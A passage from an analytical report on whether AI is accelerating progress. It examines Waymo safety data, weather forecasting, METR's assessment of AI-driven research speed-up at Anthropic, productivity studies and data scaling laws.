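Crashes with any injury are common enough to give a steadier estimate, and the estimated reduction has hardly changed. Each percentage covers all the miles driven so far, so older miles dilute any recent improvement, but a large one would still show. If the cars had avoided 90% of injury crashes in the first half of 2026, the overall reduction would have risen from 82% to about 85%.

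The measured improvement may also be approaching a limit. Of the roughly 180 injury crashes that remained, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. Even a perfect driver can be hit from behind, so better software can't prevent all of these crashes. A count that excluded crashes no driver could have avoided might show more progress, but Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault because it regards that as a legal question.

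California's figures for any contact, however minor, improved much more. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6 per million miles, down from about 10 in the previous quarter and the lowest in seven quarters, according to Hubbard. The rate at which staff had to help cars remotely stayed at 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. One good quarter doesn't establish a new trend, particularly when 48% of the miles had no rider on board.

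Waymo's crash record is still strong evidence of the level of safety its cars have reached, and other researchers can check it against reports that companies must file with the US government. But the comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The figure of "82% fewer crashes" therefore applies only to selected places, though these limits don't make the cars unsafe there. Keeping that figure steady while adding harder places would be progress.

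### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots that handle objects have no public record as useful as Waymo's. A good record would come from testing each year's best robots on the same unfamiliar chores, in homes where none of them had trained. Research groups often use their own robots, objects and rooms, so a higher score in a new announcement may only mean that the test was easier.

METR collected results from RLBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, for its comparison across fields. METR used 18 tasks and assumed a person would take as long as the recorded demonstration. But RLBench doesn't appear in METR's summary of growth rates, and a simulator can't show how a robot handles a drawer that sticks or a gripper that has worn down.

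The share of whole chores a robot completes is also a misleading measure of how fast it is improving. Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot has to get every one right. If each step fails 40% of the time, the robot completes under 1% of chores. Halving the failure rate to 20% raises that to only 11%, but halving it again to 10% raises it to 35%, and a third halving to 5% raises it to 60%. A robot that improves at a constant rate can therefore seem to make no progress for years and then suddenly become useful.

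Ashutosh Saxena's prediction of an explosion in robots' abilities by 2026 is therefore difficult to check. Robots may well have improved faster since he made it, but to know, we would need results from the same test on at least three dates. Demonstrations of different chores can't replace those results.

### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many national weather services rely on, has a record going back to 1981. Its main model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from the physics of the atmosphere. Each forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with an earlier short forecast.

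ECMWF measures how many days ahead its forecasts remain useful. It compares the predicted large-scale pressure pattern with the actual one, after subtracting what is normal for the time of year, and finds the day on which the correlation drops below 80%. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear recent improvement on this score, partly because some years' weather is easier to predict than others'. However, the typical error of six-day forecasts was the lowest on record in both hemispheres.

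The weather is easier to predict in some years than in others, so ECMWF also compares its forecasts with ones from ERA5, which uses an older, fixed version of the IFS. In an easier year both sets of forecasts improve, and the gap between them doesn't change much. By that comparison, forecast skill rose more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

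That record gain came from the physics-based system, not from AI. ECMWF credits a November 2024 upgrade, which among other things began to use air temperatures measured at weather stations. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier call it the largest improvement from a single upgrade since 2011 for ensemble forecasts of the upper air. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, which shows how uncertain the outlook is.) The previous upgrade, in June 2023, improved such forecasts by 1% to 3%, according to ECMWF, and this one improved scores outside the tropics by "several percent". With the new upgrade, winter temperature forecasts improved by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead, and rain forecasts hardly improved.

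ECMWF also has its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that such models mostly depend on analyses from the physics-based system, both for training and for the starting point of each forecast. ECMWF began running AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. In forecasts several days ahead, its errors for most variables are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the IFS. Its rain forecasts are about as good as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day later.

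Meteorologists often say that the useful range of forecasts grows by about a day per decade. By that rule of thumb, AIFS brought five to ten years' worth of progress in rain forecasting when it went into service. That jump may not mark the start of a faster trend. In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and several similar models had become slightly less skilful over the previous 12 months, though that may only mean the weather was harder to predict.

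AIFS also hasn't replaced the older system. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid points are 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the IFS. Haiden (2026) finds that the AIFS ensemble typically makes 10% to 20% fewer large errors in winter temperatures outside the tropics, though in Europe it isn't always better.

Of the systems considered here, weather forecasting shows the clearest recent acceleration, because it made two unusually large gains within about eight months. It will take several more years of scores to find out whether learned models also improve faster once they are in use.

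### Judging a whole connected system

A better model doesn't improve a connected system by the same amount. Suppose a camera captures a usable image 99% of the time, a network delivers it 99.5% of the time, and a model in a data centre interprets it correctly 90% of the time. If all three have to work and their failures are independent, we can multiply:

0.99 × 0.995 × 0.90 = 0.887

The system succeeds 88.7% of the time. The next table shows what happens if engineers cut the model's failures tenfold at each step without changing the camera or network.

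| Model reliability | System reliability | System failure rate | Reduction in system failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.7% | 11.3% | – |
| 99% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 4.6 times |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 1.1 times |

The camera and network together fail 1.5% of the time, so even a perfect model can't make the system work more than 98.5% of the time. Someone who tested only the model would see huge advances, but a customer would see one big improvement and then very little until engineers improved the camera or the network.

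Real failures are rarely independent. Heavy rain might blur the camera and weaken the network at the same moment. Because such failures overlap, the system fails somewhat less often than multiplying the reliabilities of its parts suggests. Engineers can also add a backup. If two networks are each 99.5% reliable and fail independently, both fail together only once in 40,000 attempts. A car that can brake safely without a connection doesn't need the network for braking.

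Improving one part of a system can also make another part perform worse. While preparing its May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF found that AIFS forecasts became significantly worse when they started from the new physics-based system's analysis, even though that analysis was more accurate than the old one (ECMWF, 2026). The forecasts recovered only after staff retrained AIFS on the new kind of analysis. Multiplying the reliabilities of the separate parts could not have predicted this, because each part was at least as good as before.

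The choice of comparison then affected whether the retrained model looked better than the old one. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained model's surface temperature forecasts looked worse in places when ECMWF scored each version against its own starting data. When ECMWF started both versions from the new analysis and scored both against it, the retrained model did better, which shows that retraining helped. Comparing each complete system with independent observations would better test whether users got better forecasts.

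The safest way to measure progress in a connected system is to count the jobs it finishes under the same conditions each year and record how much human help it needed. In Waymo's California figures, for example, collisions per mile fell sharply but the cars needed remote help just as often, so either number alone would give the wrong idea of how much the whole service had improved.

### When steady improvement crosses a threshold

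Many physical systems aren't used until they are safe enough, so their use can rise suddenly even if safety improves steadily. In a hypothetical example, a driverless car's rate of dangerous failures halves every year, and twelve cities each admit the cars once the rate falls to the city's limit. One city accepts 8 failures per million miles, three accept 4, six accept 2, and two accept 1.

| Year | Failures per million miles | Cities added | Total cities |
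|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The number of cities added each year rises until the fourth year and then falls, although the cars improve by the same proportion every year. Progress appears to accelerate because half of the cities chose the same limit.

Waymo's expansion has something of this pattern. It had opened seven of its ten cities within the year before March 2026, according to Liberal.gr. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 in September, and Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) put it at 15 at the end of October. In late October, Waymo also added nearly 250 square miles within about a week in places it already served (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The cars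 can't have become that much more capable in a week, and Waymo had raised $16 billion in February, so money probably explains part of the expansion.

A company's permission to operate can also expand all at once. After California's regulator approved a larger service area in August 2026, the area covered by Waymo's reports grew from five counties to 18. Hubbard notes that this shows where Waymo may operate, not where people took rides. The freeway pause, by contrast, cut the service back within days.

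When people demand high reliability, two fields that start from the same point can reach it years apart. Suppose a system can complete an hour's work half the time, and nobody will use it until it succeeds 99% of the time. If its failure rate is constant throughout the work, its average time between failures has to become 69 times as long, which takes slightly more than six doublings. That would take about two years at four months per doubling, and about ten years at the 20 months per doubling that METR measured for Tesla.

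## Whether AI has sped up AI research

The research loop runs inside a few companies that keep most of their work secret, so outsiders can't check it as easily as a car's crash record. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the increase. The first estimate has better evidence than the second, and only part of the evidence for each is public.

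### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. According to the list of materials that Zvi quotes, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, efficiency gains in training and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews.

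Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data for METR and commented on its work. METR would have had trouble interpreting the data without them, but relying on them made it dependent on the company it was assessing. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. But METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, so it's unlikely they just found what they were looking for.

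The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, the period METR uses for comparison. Almost all of that earlier period came after Epoch AI's index had started to rise faster, so if METR is right, Anthropic has sped up a second time.

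| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main calculation from the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers the noise in the scores, assuming the method is right. The wider range comes from varying how METR analysed the benchmarks, and its lower end would mean Anthropic has hardly sped up. METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

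Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it added newer models that the public can't use yet. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the part of the calculation that raised the estimate towards two.

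The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would not be real. It also suggests that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make a comparison with them misleading. Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, without finding new ones any faster.

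The best public models have also improved at a fairly steady pace since late 2024, with no sign that the pace has recently doubled. If AI had doubled the pace of research at every leading company, public models should eventually improve faster too. They might not have done so yet because the newest models are unreleased, or because Anthropic has benefited more from AI than its rivals have. So far, the evidence for a doubling comes from one company and from tasks with clear answers.

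### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, and it stresses how uncertain this is. It reached the figure partly because it is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but steady growth would only keep progress going at its old pace.

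METR also had Anthropic's records of staff numbers and training efficiency gains, along with interviews and surveys that were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. METR hasn't published how it weighed this evidence to reach 80%.

An 80% share doesn't mean that AI alone doubled the pace. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. If we start from the estimate of 1.4 instead, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.3. (Both calculations apply METR's 80% to the whole period since October 2025, although METR meant it for the end of that period.)

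METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index is a weak measure of speed, since Claude could save researchers a lot of time without leading anything, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

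The scores from spring 2026 also suggest that AI wasn't the only cause. Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, was back on it. A reader commenting on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos scores, argues that Mythos therefore hadn't sped up research enough to improve Opus. If AI had helped Anthropic find generally better methods, we'd expect both models to benefit. The jump at Mythos looks more like the result of training a bigger model. But Opus 4.7 is only one model, and it came out before most of the growth in the R&D Automation Index.

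According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in spending on staff, data or experiments.

The effects of spending and AI also overlap, because AI agents cost money to run. If a laboratory doubles its research budget, spends all the extra money on agents and makes faster progress, it could correctly credit either the money or AI. To separate the two effects, we'd need to know how much progress the laboratory would have made by spending the same money on human researchers.

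### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages before the cuts. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material, as many did.

Zvi infers that the published figures are only the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Someone who read the whole report might be more convinced that progress had sped up but still be unable to give a more exact figure.

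METR compared the public and private versions of another document, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less definite. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators.

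The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, but a factor of two matters to Anthropic because, as Naam describes it, the company has a warning threshold at about the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

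Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published its assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He thought that would worsen the risks METR worries about.

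McCandlish's second reason is serious, because a company that publishes its method for speeding up AI research gives it to everyone else. But Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

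Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. He says OpenAI, and more recently Google, have published the kind of detailed data on everyday use that Anthropic has not. Anthropic could perhaps release some of this data without revealing its training methods, since a rival couldn't learn how to build a better model from a table of how often Claude completes tasks of various lengths.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

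The most dramatic figure in METR's assessment comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

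The second reason follows from Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a research project needs 100 hours of work, done one stage after another, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work tenfold, to 8 hours. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 28 hours. It is only about 3.6 times as fast overall, even though the researcher does most of the work ten times as fast.

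| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share becomes 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

When AI speeds up only half of the work, making it much faster at that half adds little. Going from ten times faster to instant raises the overall speedup only from 1.8 times to 2 times. Extending the tenfold speedup from 50% to 80% of the work nearly doubles the overall speedup. The number of research tasks AI can help with may therefore matter more than how fast it does the ones it already handles.

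The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 could both be right. If the twelvefold gain applied to about 55% of the work that goes into a new model, and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be about twice as fast. The rest could include waiting for training runs and experiments to finish, reviewing code and deciding what to try next.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they probably won't. If programming takes almost no time, researchers can choose projects that need a lot of it, or write software that gets more out of each experiment. That would raise the total speed-up. But a laboratory may also create new delays, as Anthropic did when Claude wrote more code than people could easily review.

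METR looked for such limits in methods, data and the computing needed for training and experiments, and didn't see any significant ones that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, it says its understanding of the limits changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge it.

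Anthropic had earlier reported that staff with access to Mythos were about four times as productive, but the meaning of that claim depends on how "productive" is defined. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition. AI has made staff four times as fast if Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI assistance and instead have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The essay describes a speedup of this kind as very unlikely. Someone who writes code four times as fast but thinks and talks at the usual speed falls far short of that standard.

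### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how eight times as much code would affect research if each line were as useful as before. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

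A simple model shows how he could get such a result. Suppose research output is

code^a × other work^(1−a)

where a is the weight of coding in research. If other work stays the same and the amount of code rises eightfold, output rises by 8^a. With a weight of one-half, researchers are 2.8 times as productive, and with a weight of one-third, they are exactly twice as productive.

The answer depends heavily on how useful each line of code is. If half of the new code is padding, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold, and the two results fall to 2 and 1.6. AI can easily write a long program where a person would have written a short one, and it lets people add features that nobody would have paid a person to write. Kwa's calculation makes a doubling of researchers' output plausible if Anthropic's new code is about as useful as its old code, but Anthropic doubts that it is.

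### Surveys and controlled trials

The best-known reason to distrust estimates like those of Anthropic's staff is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to make them faster and afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

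That result comes from a small group of people using older tools, but it shows that people can misjudge both whether AI is helping them and how much. Waiting for an AI system is less tiring than programming, so an hour may feel shorter than it was. People also tend to remember a task AI finished in two minutes better than an afternoon they spent correcting its work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, recruiting 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects and paying them $50 an hour (METR, 2026). The programmers again described each task before finding out whether they could use AI for it. By then, many programmers had come to rely on AI agents. Some didn't want to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

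This kind of selection can hide a large benefit, and the problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts five of them to 50 minutes and the other five to 10 minutes, so the whole list takes half as long. If the programmer keeps the last five out of the trial because doing them by hand would be unbearable, the researchers see only the tasks that go from 60 minutes to 50. They conclude that AI makes the programmer 1.2 times as fast, when the true figure is 2.

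The trials and the surveys may therefore err in opposite directions. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). But when METR asked respondents how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected gains in speed to be larger than gains in value. Someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours works 12 times as fast, but that adds little value if the chart wasn't worth making by hand.

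Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025. Around that time, the programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. Both results could be correct, because the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. Still, they are a reason to expect that the respondents' more recent estimate, a doubling by March 2026, is too high.

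Before the Slack polls, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on similar evidence. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their productivity. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR later concluded that this was happening.

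### Research tasks at OpenAI

The success rates of OpenAI's agents avoid some of these problems because they measure whether the agents completed the work. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. OpenAI published its first report on these rates in September and announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

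"Intern" reasonably describes how people use the agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August, researchers gave the agents longer and more complex tasks across these phases, but high-level planning remained rare. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. The agents also did some troubleshooting that support teams used to do, which frees people's time but doesn't necessarily produce new ideas.

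We can estimate a speed-up from an agent's success rate. Say a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. The researcher first gives it to an agent and spends some time explaining it and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The table shows the average time the researcher spends and the resulting speed-up.

| Agent's success rate | With 20 minutes of explaining and checking | With 1 hour of explaining and checking |
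|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2 hours 39 minutes (1.1 times as fast) | 3 hours 19 minutes (0.9 times as fast) |
| 46% | 1 hour 57 minutes (1.5 times as fast) | 2 hours 37 minutes (1.1 times as fast) |
| 80% | 56 minutes (3.2 times as fast) | 1 hour 36 minutes (1.9 times as fast) |

If checking takes an hour, an agent that succeeds 23% of the time slows the researcher down, which may partly explain the result of METR's first trial. At 46%, the agent saves time in both columns. An agent whose success rate improves steadily could therefore go from slowing researchers down to saving them time within seven months, and people would notice a sudden change in its usefulness.

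The real gain could be larger because researchers can do something else while the agent works, keep the useful parts of a failed attempt, and learn which tasks aren't worth handing over. It could also be smaller if they miss mistakes and lose days to them later.

Naam thinks the agents' slow gains in reliability show that AI is much less useful for real research than benchmarks suggest. The table supports part of his argument. Most of the potential gain on a three-hour task comes from raising the success rate from 46% to 80%, and OpenAI's agents were far below 80% on tasks of that length.

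But an agent doesn't have to succeed 80% of the time to speed up research. In the example with 20 minutes of checking, it saves time if it succeeds more than one time in nine. Research may also suit unreliable agents better than most other work does. A laboratory can run twenty attempts at a faster training method and keep the one that works, if a quick test can identify it. A researcher choosing which problem to study next has no such test, and must either rely on an agent that is often wrong or decide without one.

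## Whether data from connected devices brings growing or shrinking returns

Cars, robots and phones can send back data that improve the models they run, and the data loop depends on those improvements continuing. In most studies that have measured the effect of adding data, more of the same kind brings shrinking gains, while data from new places or rare situations help much more. A fleet can improve at a steady pace if its data grow fast enough, but there is little sign so far that fleet data make improvement accelerate.

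### From the road to the model and back

A driverless car's sensors produce data throughout a trip, but most of it never leaves the car. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies can't record and send everything, and that doing so would mostly give them more recordings of ordinary driving. The car therefore needs a rule, called a trigger, for deciding what to keep, such as the data from when it brakes late for a sofa in its lane.

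A simple trigger responds to a raw signal, such as sudden braking. Others respond when the software recognises something its engineers are interested in, such as furniture on a road, or when events differ from the software's predictions. In "shadow mode", for example, the software plans a route without controlling the car, and the car saves the moments when the human driver does something else. More elaborate triggers compare a scene with the data the company already has and estimate how much the scene would add.

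Engineers set the conditions under which a Tesla saves a snapshot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Radical Scope of Tesla's Data Hoard*. The car uploads the snapshot when it next connects to Wi-Fi, then deletes its copy to free up space on its Autopilot computer, which has 32 gigabytes of storage. A video clip for fleet learning is several megabytes, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*. The company collects these clips "only in limited scenarios" and only from owners who have opted in.

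In the data centre, software labels the sofa in the clip and the lane it blocks. Engineers add the clip to the training data, retrain the model and test it before sending it to the fleet. The tests have to cover old situations as well as new ones, because a model that learns to brake for sofas may also start braking for plastic bags.

*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) names selection and labelling as the steps that determine how efficient this process is. Waymo has automated much of the labelling and runs the cycle on exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, but in 2026 it still listed finding the most valuable data among its main machine-learning challenges. The number of miles a fleet drives is therefore a poor guide to how much its model learns.

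### Learning without uploading the data

Federated learning lets a company train a model on data that stay on people's devices. A server sends each device a copy of the model. The device trains its copy on local data for a short time and sends back only the changes to the weights. The server then averages the changes, usually giving more weight to devices with more data:

new weights = old weights + Σ (nᵢ/n) × Δᵢ

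Here Δᵢ is the change from device i, nᵢ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total across all devices. If a phone with 300 examples raises a weight by 0.2 and one with 100 examples lowers it by 0.2, the server raises it by 0.1. The server then sends out the new model and the process starts again.

The method suits phone keyboards, because the next word someone types shows whether the model's suggestion was right. It suits driverless cars less well, because nobody in the car labels the scene, and the large teacher models that could do so are too big to run on board.

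Federated learning doesn't always save bandwidth. A full update to a model with 3 billion weights takes 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about a thousand times as much as a short video clip, although engineers can compress the update or train only part of the model. Updates can also reveal something about the data used to compute them, so developers may add random noise or use encryption that gives the server only the combined total of the devices' updates.

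The main benefit is access to data that people wouldn't want to upload. This can improve a model, but it doesn't make the millionth similar example more informative.

### How error falls as data grow

Researchers often find that a model's error follows a power law:

E = k·D^(−α)

E is the error, D is the amount of data, and k sets the overall level of error. The exponent α describes how much additional data reduce the error. If α is 0.1, for example, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Halving the error would take 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data.

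| Exponent α | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Yearly cut in error if data double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times as much | 7% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times as much | 19% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times as much | 29% |

If a fleet's total data double every year, its error falls by the same percentage every year. This progress is steady on a logarithmic scale but slows if we count the errors removed. If the fleet stays the same size, the percentage falls each year, because each year's data add proportionally less to the total. With α at 0.1, the error falls by 7% in the second year, 4% in the third and 3% in the fourth.

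For the error to fall at a rising percentage rate, the data must also grow at a rising percentage rate. The data loop could in principle cause this, since a better product attracts more users. But if α is 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data, and the fleet then needs 1,024 times as many cars just to keep its data growing at the same percentage rate. A car that makes half as many mistakes might attract four times as many riders, which would be enough to maintain that rate if α were 0.5, but it is hard to imagine the car attracting a thousand times as many.

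If the size of the fleet is proportional to E^(−β), where β describes how strongly demand responds to quality, then the total data grow according to dD/dt = c·D^(αβ). This is the growth equation used for the other loops, with the exponent s equal to αβ, so the loop produces acceleration only if β is greater than 1/α.

Waymo's published total of driverless miles grew by 34% in the last quarter of 2025, 29% in the first quarter of 2026 and 23% in the second, although the company wrote in December 2025 that it was accumulating driverless data at an exponentially increasing rate. Unless each mile became more useful, the model's error should have been falling more slowly by the end of that period.

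### Waymo's study of scaling

The largest published test of scaling in driving comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, or 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, to predict from five seconds of traffic how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models' loss, which is high when they give a low probability to what actually happened, fell roughly as a power law as training compute increased.

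With ten times as much compute, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same training compute, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model and needed far more data. The researchers suspect that this is partly because recorded driving is repetitive, with long stretches of going straight.

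The results also curved away from a pure power law. A formula with a floor fitted them much better:

L = aC^b + L∞

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. L∞ is the part of the loss that more compute doesn't remove. Some of it may be real uncertainty, since no amount of data can reveal which way an undecided pedestrian will turn. But the researchers think the main causes are more likely the limited dataset, overlapping examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. A floor like this can greatly reduce the returns to data. If half of a model's error can't be removed and α is 0.1 for the rest, ten times as much data cuts the total error by only 10%.

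Baniodeh and colleagues also had the models drive in a simulator, where some of the other road users reacted to the car. A model failed if it crashed, or if it made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, so models that predicted better also drove better. But compute varied by only a little over a hundredfold across the experiments, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving failures.

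The study is only a partial test of the data loop. It increased data and model size together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data. It also used no driverless miles, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from clips that a driverless fleet selected for being difficult.

Waymo's crash record can't fill those gaps. Its total mileage rose by 59% in the first half of 2026, while its estimated reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. If crashes had followed a power law in total miles, that reduction would have risen to about 86% with an exponent α of 0.5, and to about 83% with an α of 0.1. The actual figure is closer to the second case, but the record can't isolate the effect of data, and no driver could have avoided some of the remaining crashes.

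*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, in which a model trained to imitate recorded driving had nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes. Waymo's models were still improving with almost 60 million half-minute segments, so the early plateau probably comes from the smaller experiment's model or data, not from the task of driving. A company that saw such a plateau might gain more from changing its model than from enlarging its fleet.

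### Why variety matters more than volume

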